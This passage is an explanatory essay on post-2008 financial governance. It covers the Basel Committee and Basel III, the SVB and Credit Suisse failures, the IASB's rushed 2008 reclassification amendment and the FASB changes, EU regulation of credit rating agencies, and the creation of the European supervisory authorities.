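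Political direction came from the G20, a group of nineteen large economies and the EU. It had been a forum for finance ministers and central bankers since 1999, and its heads of government first met in November 2008. They set an agenda for reform, gave the standard-setting bodies tasks and called on them to review their membership. The Basel Committee then admitted more countries. In April 2009 the leaders also turned a smaller forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the standard-setters and reports to the G20 but, like the Basel Committee, has no legal powers. According to Fromage, the hope was that including finance ministries would make the board more responsive to politics, since ministers, unlike central bankers, can put a matter on their government's agenda.

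### Weak standards, industry influence or missing enforcement

Explanations of the Committee's part in the crisis fall into three groups, and only one concerns its lack of powers. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* discusses all three and argues that the failings contributed to one another.

On one account, the standards were too weak because they required too little capital and left too much of the measurement to banks. The economist Dani Rodrik adds that they ignored how much one bank's safety depends on whether the rest of the system has ready cash. He also thinks Basel I encouraged risky short-term borrowing and may have helped to bring on the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s. When calculating the capital they needed under Basel I, banks counted a loan of up to a year to a bank in a developing country at 20 percent of its value,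 and a longer loan at 100 percent. Basel II can explain only part of what happened in 2007, because American commercial banks were still using the older rules when the crisis began. American regulators did not adopt their version of Basel II until that December.

Others blame the banking industry's influence. Rodrik believes that economists and finance experts would have written far stricter rules if left to themselves. The Committee met in private, which made it easier for large banks to press their case unopposed. Quaglia found that private financial firms and trade associations in Europe and North America sent most of the responses to its public consultations, and that firms from the same regions dominated its closed meetings with the industry. This doesn't prove that lobbying changed the text, because many regulators before the crisis sincerely believed that markets worked best with little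 interference and may have agreed with the banks already.

The third explanation is a lack of enforcement, which let some countries adopt the standards late, only in part, or in their own version. The legal scholar Rosa Lastra concludes that bodies like the Committee are good at making rules and should keep doing so, but that a way to enforce the rules is missing.

Weak standards explain the failures of Northern Rock and Lehman better than missing enforcement does. Northern Rock had satisfied its regulator that it had more capital than the rules required. Lehman reported a capital ratio of about 11 percent, well above the minimum, a few days before it went bankrupt. An international inspector with full powers would have found that both met the capital rules. The Basel chapter attributes much of the standards' weakness to compromise between countries that were each protecting their own banks.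 If Fearon is right, a committee with power to punish might have found that compromise even harder to reach.

### Why the Committee survived

The Committee had more members and more influence after the 2008 crisis. The Basel chapter attributes part of this to inertia, because small revisions are easier than building a new organisation, especially when countries are losing interest in working together. Soft law also suits finance, where products change quickly and rules need frequent revision. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, along with their banks and regulators, supported it because they benefited from common standards that they could adjust at home when it suited them. Once the G20's leaders endorsed Basel III in November 2010, a country that ignored the standards risked losing credibility with other governments as well as with fellow regulators.

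The EU seemed likely to break with the Basel Committee's standards. European companies depend heavily on bank loans, many politicians feared that stricter capital rules would reduce lending, and the EU market was large enough for the EU to set its own rules. Quaglia, who interviewed officials and bankers, asked why the EU never tried to take back the standard-setting it had delegated to the Committee.

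Part of her answer is that the Committee has many principals, and those it serves best, such as the EU, have little reason to agree to change its mandate. European institutions and member states hold so many seats that one senior EU regulator admitted there were "too many Europeans" in such bodies.

The Committee's members, central banks and supervisors, also defend it at home because it gives them some independence from their own politicians. One of Quaglia's interviewees called the Committee the supervisors' "trade union". When banks complained that Basel III would harm growth, the chairman of the European Banking Authority replied that the supervisors' studies did not support this claim.

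Politicians had other ways to object, but most were weak. The European Parliament asked for Basel III to reflect European conditions, but it did so only a few months before the accord, too late to change anything important. In 2016 it questioned the Committee's secretary general at a hearing, but it had no say over his appointment or dismissal. It also asked the Committee's European members to keep it informed of the talks, but in practice they did not.

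Delayed or partial compliance worked better. When the EU wrote Basel III into law, it changed several provisions to suit its banks. Quaglia treats this as a way for politicians to override the Committee without challenging its authority, though she notes that the differences concerned only some provisions and that the EU moved closer to the Basel text in 2016. This suggests that leaving out enforcement has another advantage, because members who can ignore an inconvenient rule have less reason to leave. The drawback is that nobody can be sure the rules will be in force when a crisis comes.

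### Basel III and the published reviews

Basel III raised the capital that banks need and required more of it to be shareholders' money, which absorbs losses most reliably. It also set a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures. For the invented bank this comes to about $30 million, more than the $26.8 million that its models produced. Two other new rules covered liquidity and funding. The liquidity coverage ratio requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and the net stable funding ratio limits their reliance on funding that could disappear within a year.

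In 2017 the Committee added a floor for banks that use their own models. Their weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights gave $570 million for the invented bank, its floor would be about $413 million, however low a figure its own models produced. Bankers often call the 2017 package Basel IV or, in the United States, the Basel endgame.

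The Committee publishes reviews of members' rules to make up for its lack of enforcement powers. Twice a year it checks whether members have adopted its standards on time. Separately, a team from other member countries compares each member's rules with the Basel text. A different group then re-examines the draft report, and the full Committee approves the final version. A member with a poor grade must report, after at least a year, on what it has done to correct the problems. Fromage notes that one element of the EU's rules was graded "materially non-compliant", which is strong language for a non-binding standard. The EU later amended its rules in the direction the reviewers wanted, although other pressures may have caused the changes.

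The reviewers are colleagues of the people they grade, and they may need the same leniency when their own countries are reviewed. The Committee also samples how banks apply some standards, but the national grades cover only the written rules, so a country can earn a good grade even if its supervisors see trouble at a bank and do nothing.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, had invested deposits from technology companies in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured. According to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on 8 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

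SVB was exempt from several Basel rules because a 2018 act of Congress, and the Fed rules based on it, relaxed the requirements for banks of its size. It did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio or the net stable funding ratio, and it could exclude unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds from its capital. These exemptions did not break any US commitment, because the Committee writes its standards for internationally active banks and leaves countries free to regulate other banks more lightly.

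Applying the full Basel rules to SVB would have helped somewhat, but it would not have saved the bank once the run began. In its 2023 review, the Fed estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9 percent short of the liquidity coverage ratio in December 2022, which would have forced a discussion three months before the run. But the ratio assumes that 40 percent of ordinary uninsured business deposits might leave within a month, and SVB stood to lose about four fifths of all its deposits within two days. Most of its unrealised losses were on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, and Basel III also excludes such losses from capital.

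The Fed could have acted sooner with the powers it already had. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, presented the first findings of a review by Starling, a consulting firm. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known of Silicon Valley Bank's serious weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed. The review attributes the delay to confusion about who could decide and a culture in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It found that the 2018 changes did not cause the delay, which contradicts part of the Fed's earlier review under Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr.

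The new findings call for some caution. The Fed has not released the full report, and Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the first instalment as a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Fed of trying to "rewrite history" and had already criticised Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who was vice chair when the Fed relaxed its rules. Bowman also favours lighter capital requirements, just as Barr favoured heavier ones. But both reviews found that supervisors were slow to use the powers they had. The Basel Committee's design did not cause this delay, and the Committee's grades for written rules could not have revealed it.

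### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, by contrast, was a large international bank to which the Basel rules fully applied. Its customers were leaving after years of scandals and losses, although its ratio of shareholders' capital to weighted assets was about 14 percent at the end of 2022, well above the minimum.

The Swiss authorities also had a plan for the failure of Credit Suisse. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board had published a standard for winding up large banks without public money, and Switzerland had written similar powers into law. Under the plan, the authorities could have cancelled the bank's shares and turned certain bonds into new shares, so that investors bore the losses while the bank stayed open.

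Over the weekend of 18 and 19 March 2023, the Swiss government set aside the prepared plan and used emergency powers under the constitution to let UBS, the country's largest bank, take over Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders. It backed the deal with public guarantees. Ministers said that the prepared plan could have set off a wider financial crisis. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds worth about 16 billion francs, while the bank's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. In October 2025 a Swiss court held that the write-off had been unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

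The national authorities resorted to coercion quickly, and they had more than one legal way to do so. International standards had encouraged Switzerland to prepare a plan, but nobody outside the country could make it use the plan. An international body with enforcement powers might have insisted on it. It is hard to know whether that would have protected taxpayers or spread the panic, because no country had tried the procedure on a bank of that size.

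### The American objection, and the state of the rules in late 2026

Some American critics think the Committee already has too much power. In 2017 the vice-chair of the House Financial Services Committee called it "unacceptable" for "global bureaucrats in foreign lands" to set financial standards. Skinner (2024), a legal scholar, made the case in more detail in *Transparency in Global Governance*, testimony to the same House committee that describes a "conveyor belt" from Basel into American supervision. No legislature authorised the Basel Committee, yet its charter commits members to apply its standards at home by a set date. The Fed has mostly done so, and has often gone further than the standards require. Banks expect this and adjust before there is an American rule. American agencies must usually explain their decisions, open their records and defend their rules in court, while the Basel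 Committee can choose its agenda and evidence in private.

In reply to critics, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Basel standards take effect in the United States only through legislation or domestic rulemaking, and that American rules have sometimes departed from them. For example, Basel III relies heavily on credit ratings, but the American version differs because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to find alternatives. American regulators also helped to lead the international reforms. The service suggests that the critics' real complaint may be with independent regulators at home, who pursue their own priorities without asking Congress and then see them reflected in international agreements.

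The fate of the 2017 package in the United States supports this reply. The Committee had postponed its deadline by a year, to January 2023, because of Covid-19. That year American regulators proposed a version that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20 percent. The banks lobbied hard against it, and in March 2026 regulators proposed a replacement that would cut requirements by roughly 5 percent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian report. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new proposal contained no deadline. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's Reuters story *Bowman* (2026).

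If the Fed simply passed on Basel's standards, its proposal would probably not have changed from an increase in capital requirements to a cut. But the reversal followed a change of leadership at the Fed, not an order from Congress, so Skinner's complaint about the legislature's small role still has some force. The national process does at least allow a challenge. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued the Fed and Bowman, alleging that she met the heads of large banks in secret to shape the proposal. Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, reports that the Fed asked the court to dismiss the case because the rules were still pending.

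Delay in one country also spreads to others. The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025, but that year it postponed the part on trading risks a second time, to January 2027. The Bank of England also moved its own start date to January 2027. Both wanted to see what the United States would do because they feared putting their own banks at a disadvantage, a problem the Committee was supposed to solve.

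In late 2025 all the members, including the American ones, called for countries to apply Basel III "in full and consistently". Davies, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *The Basel consensus is cracking* (2025) that this unity is a façade. He reports a warning from Klaas Knot, a former chair of the FSB, that if Basel III unravels, countries may stop accepting one another's rules as equivalent, and American banks would then lose easy access to foreign markets. New York and London put similar pressure on foreign banks in 1987, but it is less clear that anyone could use it against the United States.

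The United States and the United Kingdom openly refused to adopt the Committee's 2022 standard on cryptoassets. The standard gives assets such as bitcoin a risk weight of 1,250 percent, so with a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, a bank needs a dollar of capital for every dollar of bitcoin it holds. The Committee began an expedited review of the standard instead of holding the two countries to it. A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee discusses recent market developments* (2026) reports that at its February meeting the Committee promised an update on the review later in the year.

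## The accounting standard-setter in October 2008

On 4 October 2008 European leaders gave the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) until the end of the month to change one of its standards, and the IASB did so in nine days. The Basel Committee took about two years to rewrite its standards after the 2008 crisis.

### A private board and the EU's right to cut its standards

The IASB, a private non-profit body based in London, began work in 2001 and writes rules for company accounts called International Financial Reporting Standards. On paper, it was well insulated from politicians in 2008. The trustees of its parent foundation chose its 14 members, and governments had no say in the appointments. Its money came mostly from accounting firms, banks and other companies, according to the IASC Foundation's *Trustees support IASB’s accelerated steps on the credit crisis* (2008).

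The International Accounting Standards Board's standards bind companies only where a jurisdiction adopts them, and national authorities enforce them. The EU has required listed companies to use them since 2005, but it adopts each standard and amendment separately. With the approval of the member states, the European Commission can also remove parts of a standard when adopting it, which accountants call a carve-out, but it cannot add anything. The EU had already done this in 2004 with IAS 39, the standard for financial instruments such as loans and bonds.

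Sir David Tweedie, the Board's chairman, described the gap in its design to British MPs in November 2008 (House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Banking Crisis*, 2008). The founders had copied the American system, in which trustees stand between the standard-setter and outside interests, but they left out the public regulator that supervises the American trustees. No international regulator existed. At first only the Europeans were really using the standards, and the rest of the world would not have accepted the Commission as overseer. This is some evidence that leaving out a public authority made the Board easier to found, though it concerns oversight of the Board rather than power over companies.

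### A bond that falls from 100 to 70

Fair-value accounting, often called mark-to-market, records an asset at the price it would fetch today. The alternative is to record it at cost and write it down only if it is impaired, meaning the owner no longer expects to be paid in full. IAS 39 used both methods, depending on how the bank had classified the asset.

Suppose a bank buys a bond for 100 and the price falls to 70, but the bank still expects full repayment. Ignoring tax and interest, the accounts would show the following.

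| Category | Value in the accounts | Effect on profit | Effect on shareholders' equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for trading | 70 | −30 | −30 |
| Available for sale | 70 | 0 | −30 |
| Loans, or held to maturity | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the bond from the top row to the bottom row before the price falls therefore reduces the bank's reported losses by 30. It also helps the bank meet its minimum capital ratio, because supervisors calculate capital starting from the equity in the accounts. For bonds in the middle row, the capital benefit depended on the country, since some supervisors already ignored unrealised losses on them.

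The date of the transfer matters a great deal because a bond enters its new category at its market value on that date. A bank that waits until the price has fallen to 70 has already reported that loss and avoids reporting only further falls. If the borrower eventually defaults, the bank must report the loss in any category.

### From the Paris summit to EU law

American rules let banks move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, and IAS 39 did not. European governments complained that this put their banks at a disadvantage.

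On Saturday 4 October the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom met in Paris. The Summit of European G8 members' *Statement* (2008) called for European banks to have the same rules as their competitors on moving assets, and welcomed the Commission's readiness to act itself. On Tuesday the EU's finance ministers repeated the end-of-month deadline. The Ecofin Council's *Immediate responses to financial turmoil* (2008) also asked for the change to apply to the third quarter, which had ended a week earlier.

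On Wednesday Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that he was urgently preparing changes to the EU's own accounting rules. He hoped that national supervisors would let banks use the changes before they became law, according to IAS Plus' *Commissioner McCreevy urges easing accounting rules for banks* (2008), a report on Deloitte's accounting news site. On Thursday the trustees, meeting in Beijing, allowed the Board to suspend its normal consultation and, in the same statement, reaffirmed their commitment to its independence. On Sunday the leaders of the euro area asked for looser rules "within the coming days", as Xinhua (2008) reported.

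The Board met on Monday 13 October. IAS Plus' notes of the meeting, *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*, report that Tweedie said the immediate issue was political. One member pointed out that American companies seldom made such transfers, because strict American rules on impairment discouraged them. The American and international impairment rules were also too different to reconcile quickly. So the Board allowed the transfers, as the American rules did, without adopting the strict impairment rules. An observer later told MPs that the Board had considered an eight-day consultation. It voted 11 to 2 to publish at once.

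On the same day, the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, promised to adjust the EU's accounting rules "this week", according to IAS Plus' *Barroso says EU will 'adjust EU accounting rules'* (2008). The EU's technical advisers approved the amendment on Tuesday, also without public consultation. On Wednesday 15 October the member states backed it unanimously and the Commission made it law. Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008), a copy of the Commission's announcement, quotes McCreevy praising the "record time".

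The amendment also let banks backdate transfers to 1 July, and the IASB (2008) then clarified in its newsletter that this applied to any transfer made before 1 November. A bank could therefore look back over up to four months of falling prices and choose which losses to leave out. In the example, it could move the bond out of the trading category in late October and date the transfer 1 July, when the bond was still worth 100.

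### The chairman's account

When Tweedie appeared before the Treasury Committee on 11 November, its chairman began by putting the words "spineless" and "caved in" to him. Tweedie answered that the Board had faced "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". He had heard that McCreevy had legislation ready, and the Board knew the EU would delete the words that restricted transfers out of the trading category. Because the Commission could only delete text, it could not have required banks to disclose what they had moved, and Tweedie thought banks could have restored assets to their original price. He also expected the United States to give up its plan to adopt international standards if Europe made another exception.

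He conceded that haste had caused a mistake in the transition rules and that the episode had damaged the Board. Other countries had had no warning of an amendment that their legislatures had to consider, and Americans were asking him whether the Board was a European body. He had considered resigning. He had no assurance that the Commission would not do the same again, and did not think he would get one if he asked.

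Tweedie had an interest in making the alternative sound terrible. IAS Plus noted that McCreevy's prepared speech proposed the American terms, under which assets move at their current value rather than returning to their original price. But it is hard to see how the Commission could have put those terms into a standard just by deleting text. Paul Boyle, head of the UK's Financial Reporting Council, also told the MPs that the alternative would have been worse.

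The Commission could not give the Board orders. It could only change EU law, but that was enough to sway the Board, which wanted one set of standards for the whole world and had Europe as its most important user.

### Which banks used the option

The banks with the least capital to spare were the most likely to use the new option. Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2023), in *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, studied 302 listed banks in 39 countries. In 2008, 124 of them reclassified assets, and 82 gained regulatory capital by doing so. Banks were less likely to reclassify available-for-sale assets where national rules already excluded unrealised losses on those assets from regulatory capital. This supports the view that banks used the option to raise their capital and not merely their reported profits.

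Across the sample, the option raised regulatory capital by about €19.1 billion, or 9 percent of what the banks gained from all the measures in the study. Government support provided €107.8 billion. The median gain among the 82 banks was only 0.09 percent of risk-weighted assets, although it exceeded one percentage point at a few. In 2009, when backdating was no longer possible, the total gain fell to €0.5 billion.

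The option changed banks' accounts more than their capital. Among 219 European banks, about a third used it extensively, and the assets they moved averaged 3.9 percent of their total assets and 131 percent of their book equity. The audit firm Mazars found that eleven of the twelve European banks it examined had used the option. According to its *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39 on reclassification of financial assets*, they avoided €13.5 billion of losses.

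The option did not reassure investors. When a bank announced that it was using the option, its share price fell about 1 percent relative to the return expected from market movements, unless it also announced a guarantee or bailout. Banks that used the option also had weaker finances in the following years, especially if they received no government support. Bischof and colleagues do not claim that the option caused this weakness, and it probably caused little of it, since weak banks were the ones that chose it.

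### The American change of April 2009

The American standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), is also a private body, but its standards bind listed companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises them. Banks lobbied against fair value in the United States too. Grant Thornton's *IFRS News* (2008) reported that the rescue bill of October 2008 contained a clause on the SEC's power to suspend mark-to-market accounting. The SEC studied the question and advised against suspension in December.

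On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that Congress would act if his board did not. They pressed him for a result within three weeks. FASB published proposals on 17 March, took comments until 1 April and voted on 2 April.

One change gave companies more room to disregard prices from distressed sales. The other reduced how much of the loss on an impaired bond counted against profit. Suppose an American bank held the bond that had fallen to 70, did not plan to sell it, and expected defaults to cost it 10. Under the old rule, once the bank judged the bond impaired, the whole loss of 30 reduced its profit. Under the new rule, only the expected 10 reduced profit, and the other 20 reduced equity directly. American supervisors generally left such unrealised losses on bonds out of regulatory capital, so the bank's regulatory capital was also 20 higher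 than under the old rule. FASB approved this second change by three votes to two.

Legal force behind a standard does not protect the people who write it from political pressure. FASB's standards had legal backing at home, and no foreign government could threaten to replace them with a modified version. FASB still gave way about as fast as the IASB had, because a legislature can always threaten to write the rule itself.

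### Lost independence or a sensible exception

The case that political pressure overrode the Board's independence rests mainly on the sequence of events. Governments set the deadline and the content, the Commission prepared to act alone, and the Board skipped the procedure that was supposed to protect it. Tweedie said the American rule was no better than the one he was replacing.

Defenders of the change had a serious argument about the rule itself. In October 2008 some assets hardly traded, and the few sales came from owners desperate for cash. Russell Picot, who spoke for the British Bankers' Association, told MPs that it was misleading to force short-term market losses into the accounts of a bank that meant to hold a loan for years. Recording such losses could also cause more of them, if banks short of capital sold assets and pushed prices down further. The amendment gave banks some relief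 and required enough disclosure for a careful reader to undo its effects on their accounts.

But the old rule was less rigid than its critics suggested. The Board's expert panel had confirmed that fair value did not mean the price in a forced sale, and that banks could use their own estimates of future payments when market data were missing. Supervisors could also have relaxed capital requirements openly and left the accounts alone. Stephen Haddrill of the Association of British Insurers similarly told MPs that accounts should give markets the best available picture and that regulators should avoid reacting to it mechanically. The amendment added only €19.1 billion of capital across 302 banks, so it probably prevented little damage, except perhaps at the few banks that gained most.

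The pressure plainly overrode the Board's procedure, but the new rule did only modest harm and modest good. The experts were the stricter side, and governments used their legal powers to make them more lenient, so power over banks would not have helped the Board. The claim about crises fits a different case, in which an authority wants to be strict and an expert body cannot help it. The EU's right to cut standards probably made it easier to let a private board write its accounting law. Seven years after the Board began work, the Commission based its threat on the same right.

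### The second demand and the Monitoring Board

Within two weeks, on 27 October, the Commission asked for three more changes in time for the year-end accounts, including permission to move assets that banks had chosen to record at fair value. This time the Board held public meetings in London, Tokyo and the United States, and said it would change nothing without proper consultation. Accountancy Age's *Europe battles over fair value carve out* reported that French officials were behind a plan for another carve-out and that other member states opposed it. The EU did not go ahead with it. The Board's promise of proper procedure may have helped, but the governments, which had been unanimous on 15 October, were now divided.

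In early 2009 the trustees announced a Monitoring Board of public authorities (*IASB and FASB announce membership of Financial Crisis Advisory Group*, 2009). Its first members included the SEC, the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator and representatives of the world's securities regulators. The Monitoring Board approves trustees' appointments and can refer problems to the trustees, but it does not write standards. The trustees had begun work on the reform about a year before the October crisis, so the crisis did not prompt it, though it may have sped it up.

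Tweedie hoped the new body would give the Board political legitimacy. It also gave the Commission a permanent seat above the trustees, alongside others who could object if the Commission pushed too hard. The EU kept its right to carve out parts of a standard. When the Board published the first part of IFRS 9, the replacement for IAS 39, in November 2009, the EU put off adopting it until 2016. IFRS 9 lets a bank move assets between categories only when it changes how it manages them, and forbids backdating the move.

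In the Covid-19 crisis of 2020, Congress acted without waiting for FASB, the American standard-setter, to give way, and passed a law that let banks postpone FASB's new standard on expected loan losses.

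## European financial committees that became authorities

The 2008 financial crisis led the EU to turn three committees of national supervisors, which could only advise and coordinate, into authorities with legal powers. One of them, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), now supervises and fines credit rating agencies, which previously had little more than a voluntary code to follow in Europe.

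A credit rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, usually as a grade from AAA down. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), Standard & Poor's and Moody's together had more than 80 percent of the market, and Fitch had about 14 percent. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so an agency that grades strictly risks losing customers. Under Basel II, its grades can also determine how much capital a bank needs.

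### The voluntary code of 2004

The large credit rating agencies still rated the energy company Enron a sound investment days before it went bankrupt in December 2001. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of national market regulators, responded with general principles in 2003. Some of the agencies then asked for something more detailed, so IOSCO published its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* in 2004.

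IOSCO's code for rating agencies has about fifty provisions. For example, an agency should separate its ratings from any consulting business, keep its analysts out of fee discussions, and review its ratings regularly. It should adopt the provisions in its own code, or explain where and why it departs from them. IOSCO left investors and regulators to decide whether an explanation was good enough. IOSCO later noted that few countries had laws on rating agencies at the time.

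The EU could have passed a law of its own. The European Parliament had raised concerns about the agencies in February 2004, and the Commission asked the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) for advice. CESR, which the Commission had founded in 2001, brought together national securities market supervisors. In March 2005 it advised against regulation for the time being. The Commission agreed in January 2006, saying the code and existing EU laws would deal with the main concerns. It said it might reconsider if compliance was poor or the market failed badly.

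### What the checks found before the crisis

CESR (2006) describes the checks, which CESR had agreed with S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller Canadian agency, DBRS. Each agency sent an annual public letter listing its departures from the code, met CESR to discuss them, and promised to explain any serious incident to the relevant national supervisor. CESR also compared the agencies' codes with IOSCO's line by line. It invited the public to describe how the agencies behaved in practice, and about 17 organisations replied.

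CESR concluded that the four agencies complied "to a large extent". It also listed departures:

- At S&P, the people who enforced the code were not independent of those who produced the ratings.
- Moody's did not disclose how much each client paid it for other services.
- Three of the four let analysts take part in some discussions about fees, in particular for complicated deals.
- All four advised borrowers on how a planned transaction would affect their rating, and none separated this service from the ratings business.

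The last of these mattered most for structured products, which are securities made by pooling loans, such as mortgages, and dividing the pool into layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses, so an agency could give the top layer an AAA grade even if many of the loans were poor. CESR noted that issuers and agencies often negotiated the structure of these deals, which it thought could create conflicts of interest. Some investors also complained that the agencies assigned too few people to monitor these products after the sale.

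CESR noticed part of the problem months before the crisis, but it could only ask for improvements and promise to look again in 2007. It acknowledged that it had "neither the resources nor formal powers" to check daily conduct thoroughly. The European Commission (2007) welcomed the report in January and, according to the Canadian trade paper Investment Executive, saw no need for a new law.

Compliance was worse among agencies outside the agreement. The German regulator had found 12 mostly small agencies that operated only in Germany, and 10 of them had not adopted or published a code.

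### Why the Commission gave up on the code

Between July 2007 and June 2008, credit rating agencies downgraded 145,899 ratings of structured products and 1,445 ratings of companies. These counts exaggerate the difference because each structured deal has several separately rated layers. But more than 80 percent of the products built on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) had started with the highest rating.

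In May 2008, CESR still preferred a voluntary approach to credit rating agencies (CESR, 2008). It saw no evidence that regulation would have prevented the problems with subprime ratings. It did want stronger checks, and proposed an international body to set standards, monitor the agencies and "name and shame" those that fell short. It thought supervisors should step in, probably with regulation, only if this failed.

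Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner who pressed for looser accounting rules later that year, rejected this advice. The Irish Times' *EU plans to regulate ratings agencies* reported that in June he called the code "a toothless wonder". Digital Insurance's *EU Floats Regulation of Rating Agencies* quotes him complaining that, despite the checks, no supervisor had got "as much as a sniff of the rot" before the crisis. That was a little unfair to CESR, which had pointed to the conflict of interest in structured products but had no right to search for proof.

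Unlike CESR, the SEC, the American securities regulator, had the right to examine rating agencies, under a law that Congress passed in September 2006 and that took effect in June 2007. SEC staff read the agencies' internal messages and published examples in July 2008, including one in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". CESR's questionnaires were unlikely to produce such evidence. But the SEC's powers came too late to stop the bad ratings, and Congress had forbidden it to regulate the methods behind them.

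In November 2008 the European Commission proposed a law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) compares four options: keeping the existing system, writing a European code with a monitor that had no enforcement powers, issuing a non-binding recommendation, and legislating. The second was close to what CESR had wanted. The Commission chose legislation because the other three could not produce binding rules or a way to enforce them. It also thought some of the code's provisions were too abstract, and it wanted a European regime comparable to the American one.

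The Commission was probably right that the code could not restore confidence in the agencies, but enforcing it earlier might not have made the ratings accurate. An agency could have kept its analysts out of every discussion about fees and still assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole United States.

### Regulation 1060/2009 and the fines

The EU adopted Regulation 1060/2009 on credit rating agencies in September 2009, ten months after the proposal. An agency in the EU must register before banks, insurers and other financial firms can use its ratings for regulatory purposes. It may not advise the borrowers it rates on how to structure their debts or products. It must publish its methods and mark its ratings of structured products so that investors can tell them from its other ratings. National supervisors enforced the regulation at first. An amendment made ESMA the sole supervisor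 of registered agencies from July 2011.

ESMA can demand documents, inspect offices, suspend a credit rating agency's right to issue ratings or withdraw its registration. Before imposing a fine, it appoints an independent investigator, and the agency can respond to the findings. ESMA's board then decides, and the agency can appeal.

| Year | Agency | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DBRS | €30,000 | Weak internal controls |
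| 2017 | Moody's | €1.24 million | Poor explanation of how it rated nine international bodies, including the EU |
| 2019 | Fitch | €5.13 million | Rating companies that had a large Fitch shareholder on their boards |
| 2021 | Moody's | €3.7 million | Conflicts of interest involving its shareholders |

These are small sums for such companies, partly because the regulation caps the starting amount for a fine at €750,000 per infringement. ESMA also fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each in 2018 for publishing credit ratings without registering, but the appeal board found that the banks had not been negligent, so the fines were cancelled.

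The regulation also forbids ESMA to interfere with the content of ratings, so an agency can issue a wrong rating without breaking the law. The new rules did not cover the ratings that had contributed to the crisis. The heaviest penalties for those ratings came in the United States, where S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid almost $864 million in 2017 to settle claims by the Justice Department and a number of states. The department did not sue S&P until 2013, and it did so under a law from 1989.

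### What the advisory committees could not do

CESR was one of three similar committees. The other two, for banking and insurance, started work in 2004. The committees advised the Commission on detailed rules and encouraged national supervisors to apply EU law in the same way, but their guidelines were not binding. Alexandre Lamfalussy's group of experts, which designed this system in 2001, saw a single European regulator as a possible later step that might require a change to the EU treaties, whereas the Commission could set up a purely advisory committee by its own decision. This is fairly good evidence that leaving out powers made the committees easier to create, although few governments wanted a European regulator anyway.

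In late 2008 the Commission asked a group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, how to repair supervision. In February 2009 the de Larosière Group reported that the committees could do little to help manage the crisis because they had no legal power to take decisions. For example, they had failed to agree on a common policy on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). After Lehman Brothers failed, national regulators restricted short selling of bank shares one after another, each with its own rules.

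The group also found that the committees had too few staff and that their peer reviews were ineffective. Because the committees had never been able to take urgent decisions, they had not developed the attitude or procedures for doing so. More legal power would therefore not be enough unless they also changed how they worked.

National supervisors, who did have powers, also performed badly. The report cites the British supervision of Northern Rock and failures over the German bank IKB and the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis. It adds that some supervisors had not been frank with their foreign colleagues about weak banks, and that legal powers varied greatly from country to country. The House of Lords (2009) likewise found that supervisors in the UK, the EU and the rest of the world had failed to foresee the crisis. Giving the committees legal powers might have produced a common rule on short selling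 in 2008 but would hardly have prevented the crisis.

The group recommended replacing the committees with three authorities and leaving daily supervision to the national supervisors. It opposed having the European Central Bank supervise individual banks, partly because political pressure during bank rescues might threaten the central bank's independence. In 2013 the EU's governments gave the central bank that task for the euro area, and it took over in November 2014.

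The three authorities opened in January 2011: ESMA in Paris, the European Banking Authority (EBA) in London, and an authority for insurance and pensions in Frankfurt. They can settle some disputes between national supervisors with binding decisions. They also draft detailed technical standards, which become law when the Commission adopts them.

### The power to act in an emergency

Each authority can give orders if events seriously threaten the markets or the stability of the financial system. The procedure has several steps.

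1. The authority, the Commission or the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, asks the Council of the EU to declare an emergency.
2. The Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, decides whether to do so. The declaration expires after a month unless the Council renews it.
3. The authority may then order national supervisors to take particular measures, if a coordinated response is necessary and the measures serve to apply existing EU law.
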